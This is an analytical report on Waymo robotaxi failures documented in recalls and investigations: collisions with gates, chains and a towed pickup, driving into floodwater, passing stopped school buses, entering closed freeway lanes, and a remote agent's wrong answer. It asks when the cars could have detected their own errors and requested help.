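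Sensors could miss a chain across an entrance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about four inches apart at 100 feet, so much of a chain an inch thick could hang between two of them. The few points that land on it may look like noise. A human driver may not see every link at that distance either, but a post on each side of an entrance is a strong hint that something hangs between them.

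Gates are probably harder for a robotaxi to interpret than to detect. A closed gate is large, but a map made while it was open would show a drivable lane. The car then has to decide whether a barred, partly see-through object blocks that lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed these collisions either to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the car responded to the detection, but didn't say how many each error caused. This wording could cover a chain the software detected too late, a gate it labelled as something else, or a barrier it identified correctly but gave too little weight. The pole recall describes the mechanism far more specifically, perhaps because it concerned a single crash.

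NHTSA cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more that occurred between February and December 2024. Waymo said it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before the investigation began and was updating its software.

Waymo released the software it counts as the remedy on 7 November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. According to Waymo, the software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last of the 16 took place on 11 December, partway through the rollout. Waymo did not specify whether that car had the new software, so it is unclear whether the remedy failed to prevent the collision or had not yet been installed.

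Waymo decided on the recall only on 1 May 2025, about four months after the last car had received the update. In the meantime, it had been discussing with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of autonomous vehicles. That is a different standard from whether a competent driver would have avoided a crash, because a fleet could crash less often per mile than human drivers and still have some crashes that almost no attentive human would have. The overall rate matters more for most purposes, but a crash that a competent driver would easily avoid is better evidence of a specific flaw in the software, and every car has the same flaw.

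NHTSA also asked Waymo for a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each incident, and for video of any involvement by remote assistance. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), it asked whether the car or its supporting systems had detected a potential or actual collision each time, and how Waymo had first learned of the incident. The answers would do much to show which of these collisions were silent failures, but they do not appear in Waymo's recall reports, so it remains unclear whether any of the 16 cars asked for help before hitting a barrier.

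NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months, without taking further action. By then it had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. These totals cover all the kinds of behaviour under investigation, so they don't show how often cars hit gates. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that the agency cited Waymo's recalls, including the one for gates and chains, as a reason for closing the investigation. The closure is therefore better evidence that Waymo had issued remedies than that its cars now met the competent-driver standard.

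### Two collisions with one towed truck

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

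Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo provided no clock times, so the timing can't be stated more precisely than "several minutes". Both collisions happened at low relative speed, with the vehicles travelling in the same direction.

According to Waymo, its software may have incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move, whereas in the pole crash the software misjudged the harm of hitting a stationary object. Most vehicles' movement is fairly easy to predict, because a car usually goes roughly where it points and a trailer usually swings back into line behind whatever is pulling it. But the pickup was being towed facing backwards, and its steered wheels, now at the rear, were turned to one side, so it kept travelling at an angle.

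Waymo did not say what its software had predicted instead. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move directly behind the tow truck and clear the lane. In that case, there would have been no reason for the Waymo car to slow down, even though the pickup was in plain view.

A wrong forecast should be easier for a car to catch than a wrong damage score, because the car soon finds out whether the forecast was right. The software can compare the two positions directly:

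forecast error = distance between where the object is and where the software expected it to be

If the software predicts that the pickup will move two feet to the left over the next second and the pickup stays where it is, the error is two feet. One error could be noise. A series of errors in the same direction suggests that the software is modeling the object's motion incorrectly, which would be a good reason to slow down or request help. Waymo described the pickup as "persistently" out of line, so its software may well have produced such a series. The low relative speeds also suggest that the Waymo cars approached slowly enough to collect some evidence. With a pole, by contrast, there may be no sign that the damage score is wrong until the car hits the pole.

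In its report, Waymo does not say whether its software made this comparison, whether either car asked for help, or whether the first car registered its own collision. If it did, Waymo had several minutes to warn the second car, and its remote agents usually answer requests within seconds. Either Waymo sent no warning or the warning did not work.

Waymo called this combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it probably is. But once such a truck is on the road, every Waymo car that comes up behind it has the same software and is liable to make the same mistake. Human drivers vary more, so if one misjudges the truck, the next may well not. The second collision is therefore only weak evidence that Waymo was wrong about the rarity, though it does show how a fleet can repeat an error before anyone corrects it.

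Waymo began updating the software on 20 December and had reached every affected car by 12 January 2024. It decided on a recall in February, after several discussions with NHTSA. The update may not have covered every unusual load. NHTSA's list of incidents from that May, four months after the update was complete, includes a video of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree in Phoenix. The agency then asked Waymo how its system handled normally stationary objects that appear to be moving, such as those on a trailer. The video can't prove that a bad forecast was the cause, but NHTSA evidently suspected that towed objects were a wider problem.

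### Floodwater the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

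Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that could be impassable. The sensors picked up the water and the software flagged it as possibly too deep to cross, so the failure was an under-reaction to a correct detection.

The car probably had enough room to stop before it reached the water. At a moderate rate of braking for a wet road (3 metres per second squared), a car needs about 175 feet to stop from 40 mph, but only about 44 feet from 20 mph. Slowing down therefore shortened the distance the car needed to stop, though Waymo hasn't published how much it slowed or how far away it was when it detected the water.

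Waymo may have chosen this design because stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most water on a road is a puddle that a car can cross slowly. Slowing down is a compromise between stopping and carrying on. It works well if the uncertainty is about how much spray the car will throw up, but it does little to reduce the danger if the water might carry the car away, because the car still ends up in the water.

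One complication is the word "potentially". The software might have thought the water was probably shallow, in which case the car also misjudged its depth. Even so, the estimated risk was presumably far from negligible. With the invented costs from section 1, a car should ask for help once the risk of failure exceeds one in 500, and it would be odd to call water "potentially untraversable" at a lower risk than that. ("Potentially" is Waymo's word in a report written afterwards, so the software may not have had a category by that name.)

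In another sense, the car did fail to detect its own error, because it did not recognise that its planned response to the water was inadequate. The software may have registered the water, applied the response its designers had specified, and treated the problem as solved. If so, a help request triggered by uncertainty about what to do would not have been sent, even though the car had sensed the danger. A trigger tied directly to the detection of deep water would not have this weakness.

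Waymo did not disclose whether the San Antonio car asked for help before driving into the floodwater, so there isn't enough evidence to call this a silent failure. Waymo's cars often resolve a question on their own before an agent answers, so the car may have asked and then driven in before anyone replied. In that case, driving in without an answer was also a mistake.

### The search for a flood remedy

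Waymo's first remedy, an interim update, kept cars away from places and weather in which they might meet a flood on a fast road, but it did not change how a car responded if it met one anyway. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, and several Waymo cars got into trouble. Claims Journal (2026) reported that one reached a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, one of the signals Waymo uses to plan for floods. The Next Web observed that the update had not been enough to prevent the incident.

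Waymo said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that an unoccupied car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which could mean that it stopped before the water or in it. AJC (2026) reported that one car in Atlanta had to be recovered and a handful of others were temporarily held up. If the recovered car was the one in Waymo's statement, it probably stopped too late.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, turning a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours. It first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park (AJC, 2026). As in the Phoenix alley, the car chose a place to pull over without properly accounting for what was there. Knudsen also said the car slowed less than she expected before it hit a second pool of water (The Washington Times, 2026). It may have underestimated the depth,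 or estimated it correctly and slowed too little, but a passenger couldn't tell which.

It is unclear whether a final remedy now exists. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that its report did not describe the remedy and that it had to file an amended report. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public amendment that describes a finished remedy. Waymo did file such an amendment for its recall over freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so neglected paperwork is probably not the only reason this one is missing.

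CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported in September that Waymo was carrying passengers in the city again, after software updates to improve how its cars detect floodwater and adjust their navigation. The navigation change is more relevant, since the car in April had already detected the water. Waymo opened the service to everyone in San Antonio on 14 October, as it announced in *From the road* (2026). It presumably considers the updates good enough for normal service, but it hasn't publicly explained what a car now does when it meets water it may not be able to cross.

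An incident in San Francisco on 18 November differed from the one in April. Water spouting from manhole covers had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) described a Waymo car that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Stopping was the safer error, but it made the traffic jam worse. One incident is not enough to tell whether the new software was responsible. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day because of the rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

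## Waymo, school buses and closed freeway lanes: one goal overriding another

In San Antonio, the Waymo car detected floodwater and failed to stop. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars did stop for school buses, or began to, but then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo traced this to a feature meant to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way. A similar conflict between goals may explain why some of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026.

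An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm from the driver's side while children get on or off. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, notes that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary. Drivers must then stay stopped until the bus has finished loading or unloading, and Waymo's cars failed to do this.

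### Why the cars drove on

Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The error developed in five steps:

1. The car approached a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and correctly slowed or stopped.
2. While the car was yielding, its software predicted what the vehicles around it intended to do.
3. From those predictions, the software concluded that the car might be impeding the school bus or another "priority vehicle". Waymo's software tries not to hold up certain vehicles, including school buses and public buses.
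4. The software decided that the car should move on so that it would no longer be in the way.
5. The car drove past the bus before the lights had gone off or the arm had folded back.

The feature is sensible in most traffic. If a robotaxi blocks a city bus that is trying to pull out, dozens of passengers have to wait for one empty car. Cruise's cars likewise pulled over after minor collisions to keep the road clear. At both companies, a car followed a rule for getting out of the way when it should have stayed where it was.

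School buses are difficult because the car must stop for them and also avoid holding them up. These two goals normally agree, since a waiting car can't delay a bus that is stopped with its arm out. They conflict if the software wrongly predicts that the bus is about to leave. They can also conflict when the software correctly predicts that the car is in a bus's way. For example, the Waymo car may be blocking a city bus behind it, but the city bus has to wait for the children too.

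### An old feature and a new forecast

The cars already had the courtesy feature, but according to Waymo they began to drive on only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it more often classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way.

Waymo hasn't published how its software ranks goals. A much simplified version might have three rules, with the first taking priority over the others:

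1. If the car is impeding a priority vehicle, move out of the way.
2. If a school bus is loading or unloading, stay stopped.
3. Otherwise, continue the trip.

Suppose the old prediction method almost never classifies a waiting car as impeding a stopped school bus. The second rule then applies instead of the first, and the car waits, so the wrong ranking has no effect. Now suppose the new method classifies the car that way in one encounter out of 100. In that encounter the first rule applies and the car drives past the children, although nobody has changed the rules.

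The same thing can happen if the software weighs costs instead of following a fixed order:

cost of waiting = (chance of impeding a priority vehicle) × (penalty for impeding it)

If the penalty for impeding a bus is 100 and the penalty for passing one that is loading children is 50, the car waits as long as it estimates the chance of impeding at below 50%. With the old forecast at 5%, waiting has an expected penalty of 5, so the car stays. If a new forecast raises the chance to 60%, the expected penalty rises to 60 and the car passes the bus. The mistake is in the penalties, since passing a bus that is loading children should carry a far higher penalty than impeding one, but it doesn't affect what the car does until the forecast exceeds 50%.

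So the defect needed both a wrong ranking and a forecast that made that ranking matter. Waymo corrected the ranking, so the updated software no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. This is a sounder repair than adjusting the forecast alone, because any method for predicting what a bus driver will do next will sometimes be wrong, and with the right ranking the car stays stopped anyway.

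This kind of fault is hard to find by testing components separately. The courtesy feature would have passed a test of whether the car makes way for a city bus, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average than the old one. The problem appears only when the two run together beside a loading school bus. Waymo could have looked for it by replaying recorded bus encounters through the new software before release, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

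A car can also abandon a correct stop because it no longer detects the reason for stopping. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals followed a collision of this kind. The car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Planning software makes a new decision many times a second, so a car stays stopped only if every decision is to stay stopped. When a school bus stops for a minute, the software could have to make that decision several hundred times in a row.

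### A plan with no error in it

A car with this defect might not have requested help, because it had identified the bus and responded to it. It then had a forecast, a goal and a clear path, and it drove on because its ranking favoured that over waiting. A trigger that looks for unknown objects, failed sensors or the lack of a workable plan would have found none of these.

Driving on may even have prevented some help requests. A long stop is an obvious reason for a car to request help, so some of the Waymo cars might eventually have done so if they had kept waiting.

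Even so, these cars had better information for detecting their mistake than the Cruise car or the car that hit the Phoenix pole. The Cruise car had recorded the pedestrian in the wrong position, and the Phoenix car had assigned the pole the wrong damage score. A Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus had presumably detected the lights or the arm that made it illegal to drive on. Its software could therefore have requested help whenever the car was about to pass a bus it had stopped for.

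That trigger is hard to think of in advance. A general trigger that fired whenever two goals called for opposite actions would be useless, because ordinary driving is full of such conflicts. A car edging around a parked van, for example, gives up some distance from oncoming traffic to make progress. Designers therefore have to decide which conflicts matter. Software with 20 goals has 190 pairs of goals, and each pair may need a different ranking in different situations. An update to one component can also bring two goals into conflict that rarely conflicted before, as the August release apparently did.

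The public record does not show whether any of the cars in the recall requested human help. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) when the car had requested remote assistance in each incident. It also asked what criteria the automated driving system or a remote agent used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus, but neither answer is public.

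A silent failure is the most likely explanation for the incidents that match the recall, because Waymo attributes the decision to proceed to the software itself. Video alone can't confirm that an incident matches, because a car may also stop and then drive on after a wrong answer from a remote agent, as one did on 12 January 2026.

### The fix, and the recall that followed it

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out. Police didn't issue a citation. Between 25 September and 14 November, Waymo received 12 citations that it later linked to the defect. None of the incidents involved a collision.

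Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular software release. The fix reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 12 citations, like the last of the gate collisions in 2024, came partway through a rollout.

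Austin's school district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last car. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company refused to suspend service around schools because it believed the fix was enough.

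In the recall report, Waymo played down the danger to children by saying that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus. This is probably true, and they would help protect a child already in view. But the law stops traffic at school buses because children step out from in front of them, where approaching drivers can't see them until the last moment.

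A later crash shows that detecting a child promptly does not always prevent a collision. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, Blad reported. The car still hit her, causing minor injuries. No school bus seems to have been involved, but a bus hides a child at least as well as an SUV does.

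### Incidents outside the recall's dates

Few cars had the faulty software before mid-September 2025, and none had it after 17 November. Comparing the reported incidents with those dates shows how many the defect could explain.

| Period | Incidents on record | Could the defect explain them? |
|---|---|---|
| May to mid-September 2025 | Atlanta's count starts in May and Austin's with the school year in August, but neither district has published a breakdown | Hardly any |
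| Mid-September to 17 November 2025 | 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect, and most of Austin's first 19 incidents | Yes, for at least the 12 |
| After 17 November 2025 | Austin incidents on 1 and 19 December and 12 and 14 January, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified | Only if the fix failed |

Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November. It told NHTSA that five incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district may have counted from 5 November, when Waymo began the update, or from 17 November, when Waymo finished it. If the five were among the 19, as seems likely, at least 14 happened before Waymo completed the update.

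Waymo linked 12 citations across all cities to the defect, so at least two of Austin's incidents are missing from that figure, and more if any of the 12 happened in Atlanta. Some of the missing incidents may have had a cause other than the defect. But the police may not have issued a citation each time, and the district may have recorded a few incidents in August or early September.

Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the Austin count at 20 in early January, and Blad put it at 23 later that month. The four publicly dated incidents after November would account exactly for the increase from 19 to 23. The first was on 1 December, beside a bus that was loading, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. On 19 December a car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more followed in January,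 and NTSB investigators note that the second, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. A count that starts in May probably includes at least one incident from around then, about four months before the faulty software was in wide use. (News reports as late as November 2026 still gave 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, which appear to be older totals.)

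Waymo's own wording also suggests that the August release may have made an existing problem worse. Its engineers found the defect while looking into "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, and the earlier rate may not have been zero. The remedy may therefore have returned the fleet to roughly that earlier rate.

### What the Atlanta car could see

The incident that started the federal investigation may not fit the defect either. It happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, and NHTSA learned of it from a news report. The agency described it the following month in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

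A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, and turned left again to drive down the road past the whole left side. Students were getting off on the right side of the bus as the car passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to stop children from walking where the driver can't see them. The car then passed the extended stop arm.

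Waymo said at the time that the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. This is plausible for the stop sign, which was on the far side of the bus. School buses carry their flashing lights at the front and back, so these may also be hard to see from the side. But children were getting off the stopped bus right in front of the car, and the bus's control arm was out, so most human drivers would have known to stop even without seeing the lights.

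The angle also explains only the start of the manoeuvre. As the car came around the front of the bus, the front lights and then the stop arm should have come into view, but the car kept going. Its software may still have missed the signals, or it may have detected them and rated continuing as safer than stopping in front of the bus, where the children might cross. The second explanation would be another conflict between goals, though not the one in the recall.

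The date matches the first known event in Waymo's recall report, but the descriptions don't quite match. In Waymo's account, the car slowed to 5 mph, and the company found the event through its own monitoring. In NHTSA's account, the car stopped, and the agency heard about it from the media. The two accounts could describe one incident or two incidents on the same day.

If Waymo is right about what the Atlanta car could see, the recall probably doesn't cover the car's initial mistake. The defect occurs when the software recognises a loading school bus but ranks something else above staying stopped for it. A car that hasn't detected the flashing lights or the extended arm treats the bus as an ordinary obstacle to drive around. The remedy wouldn't help either, because it applies only when the software has detected that the lights are flashing or the arm is out.

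NHTSA opened its investigation, PE25013, on 17 October on the basis of a single incident. But it noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and called the likelihood of similar earlier incidents high. Its December letter defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly than Waymo's recall did. The definition covered any car that passed a school bus whose arm was out, whether or not the car had slowed first, and any car that passed as the arm was starting to extend.

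### Violations after the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query into whether Waymo's remedy worked in 2,895 vehicles. The agency closed PE25013 at the same time and carried its questions over into the query. It said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every affected car was supposed to have the fix. The query will also look for the causes of those later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

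"A majority" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the fix had lasted nearly 51 weeks when the query opened. The fleet's weekly mileage also roughly doubled over that time. So more incidents could have happened after the fix even if each car became much less likely to pass a school bus.

The total number of incidents would settle much of this, but it isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. If NHTSA counted the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect, all from before the cut-off, at least 13 incidents must have come afterwards. Thirteen in 51 weeks would be about one every four weeks, compared with about four every three weeks while the defect was active, a fall of around 80%. At the earlier pace, there would have been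 about 68 incidents after the fix. NHTSA described the total only as "a large number", which doesn't narrow the range much. School holidays complicate the comparison further.

Whatever the rate, the remedy clearly did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. There are several possible reasons:

- The new ranking may not apply in every situation where it should.
- Some cars may have failed to register the bus's signals, as Waymo said of the first Atlanta incident.
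- Remote agents may have given wrong answers, as one did on 12 January.
- A later update may have created some new conflict.

Any of these except a wrong answer could involve a silent failure, and a car that never registered the signals is the least likely to have asked for help.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reported Waymo's reply that it had not received a citation involving a school bus since March. If incidents had stopped by then, those after the fix would all fall within about four months of it, and some further change in the spring may have helped. But incidents could have continued without citations, because someone has to record a violation, usually with a camera on the bus, and the police have to act on it. Waymo's first known incident, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

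As of early December 2026, the query was still open and NHTSA had not announced any findings.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles over freeway construction zones may also have involved goals in the wrong order. In the amended recall report, which NHTSA published in July 2026, Waymo said that its cars could enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed. This could happen because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

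The cars entered closed lanes in two places. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo said that those cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones marking off a lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo gave both of its explanations for the Bay Area cars but did not say how many cars each one applied to.

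It did not name the other hazards. One possibility is ordinary traffic. A closed lane is usually much emptier than the lanes beside it, so software that scores each path by its distance from other vehicles could find the closed lane attractive. Suppose there is a queue ahead in the open lane and the software gives that path a cost of 30. The closed lane has no traffic in it, so its cost depends on the cones:

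cost of the closed lane = (estimated chance that the lane is closed) × (penalty for entering it)

With a penalty of only 20, the car will enter the lane even if it is certain that the lane is closed, because 20 is less than 30. This is purely an error of priority. If the penalty is 1,000 but the software estimates only a 1% chance of a closure, the expected penalty is 10 and the car enters because it has failed to recognise the closure. With a penalty of 50 and an estimate of 50%, the expected penalty is 25 and the car still enters. Either a higher penalty or a more confident estimate that the lane was closed would have kept it out, so Waymo's "and/or" is a fair description of such a case.

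Like the cars that stopped for school buses, a car that noticed the cones but gave them too little priority had the information it needed to ask for help. On a freeway, however, it may have had only a second or two to act on that information. Waymo's report does not mention whether any of the 13 cars requested help before or after entering the closed lanes.

At least one car that entered a construction zone apparently had passengers. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that in May a Waymo drove a couple in San Francisco through a construction zone at dangerous speed while police chased it. Waymo's remedy includes a better response to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a construction zone, perhaps because of this ride.

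The rest of the remedy dealt with both explanations. The update, which reached every driverless car between 16 and 29 June, made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and ranked those zones higher against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it "may be" in one. Slowing down in a construction zone gives workers time to get clear and makes any collision less severe, although it was not enough in San Antonio's floodwater.

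Outside the car's software, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a construction zone. It did not explain what remote agents can now do. Slowing the car should make their help more useful, because in the five seconds a quick answer might take, a car travels nearly 480 feet at 65 mph but about 180 feet at 25 mph. The new capability applies only after a car has entered the zone, so it limits the consequences of the mistake but does not prevent it. It also depends on the car or a person detecting that the car is in a construction zone.

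### Back on the freeway, and off again

When Waymo first reported the construction-zone defect in June, its only remedy was to restrict freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, the fleet had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

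California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and to a car that had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Rivers adds that the car on Highway 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

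It is unclear whether the three cars near Burlingame were the same three described in the recall notice. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, the day before the update, but the recall notice dates its group to 9 November, after the update. If both dates are right, Waymo had two such groups within five days.

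The autumn incidents suggest that the June remedy was incomplete, but they don't show which part fell short. The new recall, 26E-086, as quoted by Wilkins, describes the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Unlike the June report, this phrase doesn't mention other hazards, so Waymo may have fixed the ranking but not the recognition problem. If so, the remaining failures are the kind least likely to produce a request for help. But the wording would also fit a car that recognised a closure and still failed to avoid it, and Waymo has not said whether any of the 11 cars asked for help.

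Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had taken its cars off California's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

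## Would asking have helped? Wrong answers and lost seconds

A request for help prevents a failure only if the answer is right and arrives in time, so asking might not have prevented every silent failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a question about it. The car had plenty of time to wait, but the agent gave the wrong answer and the car drove past the bus.

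### The question from East Oltorf Street

The best account so far is a preliminary one from the NTSB. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

The first vehicle to stop for the bus was an empty Waymo car coming the other way. While it stood there, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, and the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane to the right of the Waymo car before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody crashed.

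Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them presumably had people at the wheel. Those drivers were on the spot, so distance alone may not explain the agent's mistake. (Some of them may have understood perfectly well what the bus was doing and driven on anyway, which is a different failing.)

The software had done well until the reply came. It had stopped when at least four drivers hadn't, and it was uncertain about the fact that mattered. The agent's reply removed that uncertainty, so the car no longer had a reason to stay. Without a way to request help, it might have waited for the bus to leave.

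According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB doesn't say that, or make clear whether the question came before or after the first three cars. If the cars did prompt the question, the software treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence that the bus might not be loading. The agent may have drawn the same conclusion from the fourth car.

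The NTSB is investigating the incident as HWY26FH007, with Waymo and the school district as parties. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the board later added a 25 March incident in which another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus. It is unclear whether that car requested help. As of early December 2026, the board hadn't announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

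Waymo doesn't seem to have publicly explained the agent's wrong answer. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said on 23 January that the Austin incidents had involved no collisions and that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, Education Week (2026) reported. Even if true, that doesn't explain the answer. McNamara's letter to Senator Markey, written five weeks after the incident, describes at length how Waymo trains and tests its agents but doesn't mention the incident.

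### Advice the car can't check

Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice.

Licensing and network delay probably don't explain the agent's wrong answer. Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median delay between its cars and its American centres at 150 milliseconds each way. The stop arms were apparently out for the whole exchange, so the agent's picture would have had to be many seconds old to mislead the agent.

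The third question is worth asking because all seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. McNamara gives an example in which a Waymo car delays taking a suggested path because it has spotted a cyclist about to enter it. In that case, the car has better evidence than the agent and can overrule a bad suggestion. But the safeguard is weakest on the questions where a car most needs advice. In Austin, the car asked about something its software hadn't settled, so it had little to check the answer against. A check for collisions wouldn't have helped either if the path past the bus was clear.

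An invented example shows how much weight an answer can carry. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which combines a prior estimate with new evidence:

P(active | "No") = (0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

An agent's "No" lowers the estimate from 70% to 2.3%, which is the correct inference if agents are this reliable. But 2.3% is still more than ten times the one-in-500 threshold from section 1, so the car should keep waiting or ask again. A car that treats "No" as final doesn't check the new estimate against the threshold. Waymo hasn't published whether its cars weigh an agent's answer or just accept it.

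### Why a person might say no

*Guiding, not Driving* (2025), which presents a command-based interface for remote staff, lists safety as an advantage of advising a car over driving it remotely. It cites a Department of Transportation figure that human error is responsible for 94% of American accidents. Giving advice removes the human's steering and braking errors, but the human can still misjudge a situation, and if the car acts on the wrong answer, the misjudgement becomes a driving error.

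Nobody has published what the Austin agent saw. The angle was probably good, because the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearer the Waymo car. But the car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so glare may have made the picture worse, and passing cars may have briefly blocked the view. A still image or choppy video can also miss a strobe light's flash, but none of these problems would hide two extended stop arms for long.

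In Atlanta in September 2025, by contrast, an agent looking through the car's cameras would have had the same blind spot that Waymo described. The agent would have had to infer from the children getting off that the bus was unloading.

The wording of the question may have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. An agent might also take "signals" to mean turn signals. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what driverless cars should do when they can't continue, argues that remote guidance has to take a form the car can interpret without ambiguity. A yes-or-no reply meets that requirement, but the human still has to resolve any ambiguity in the question. "Are the red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out?" would have been harder to misread.

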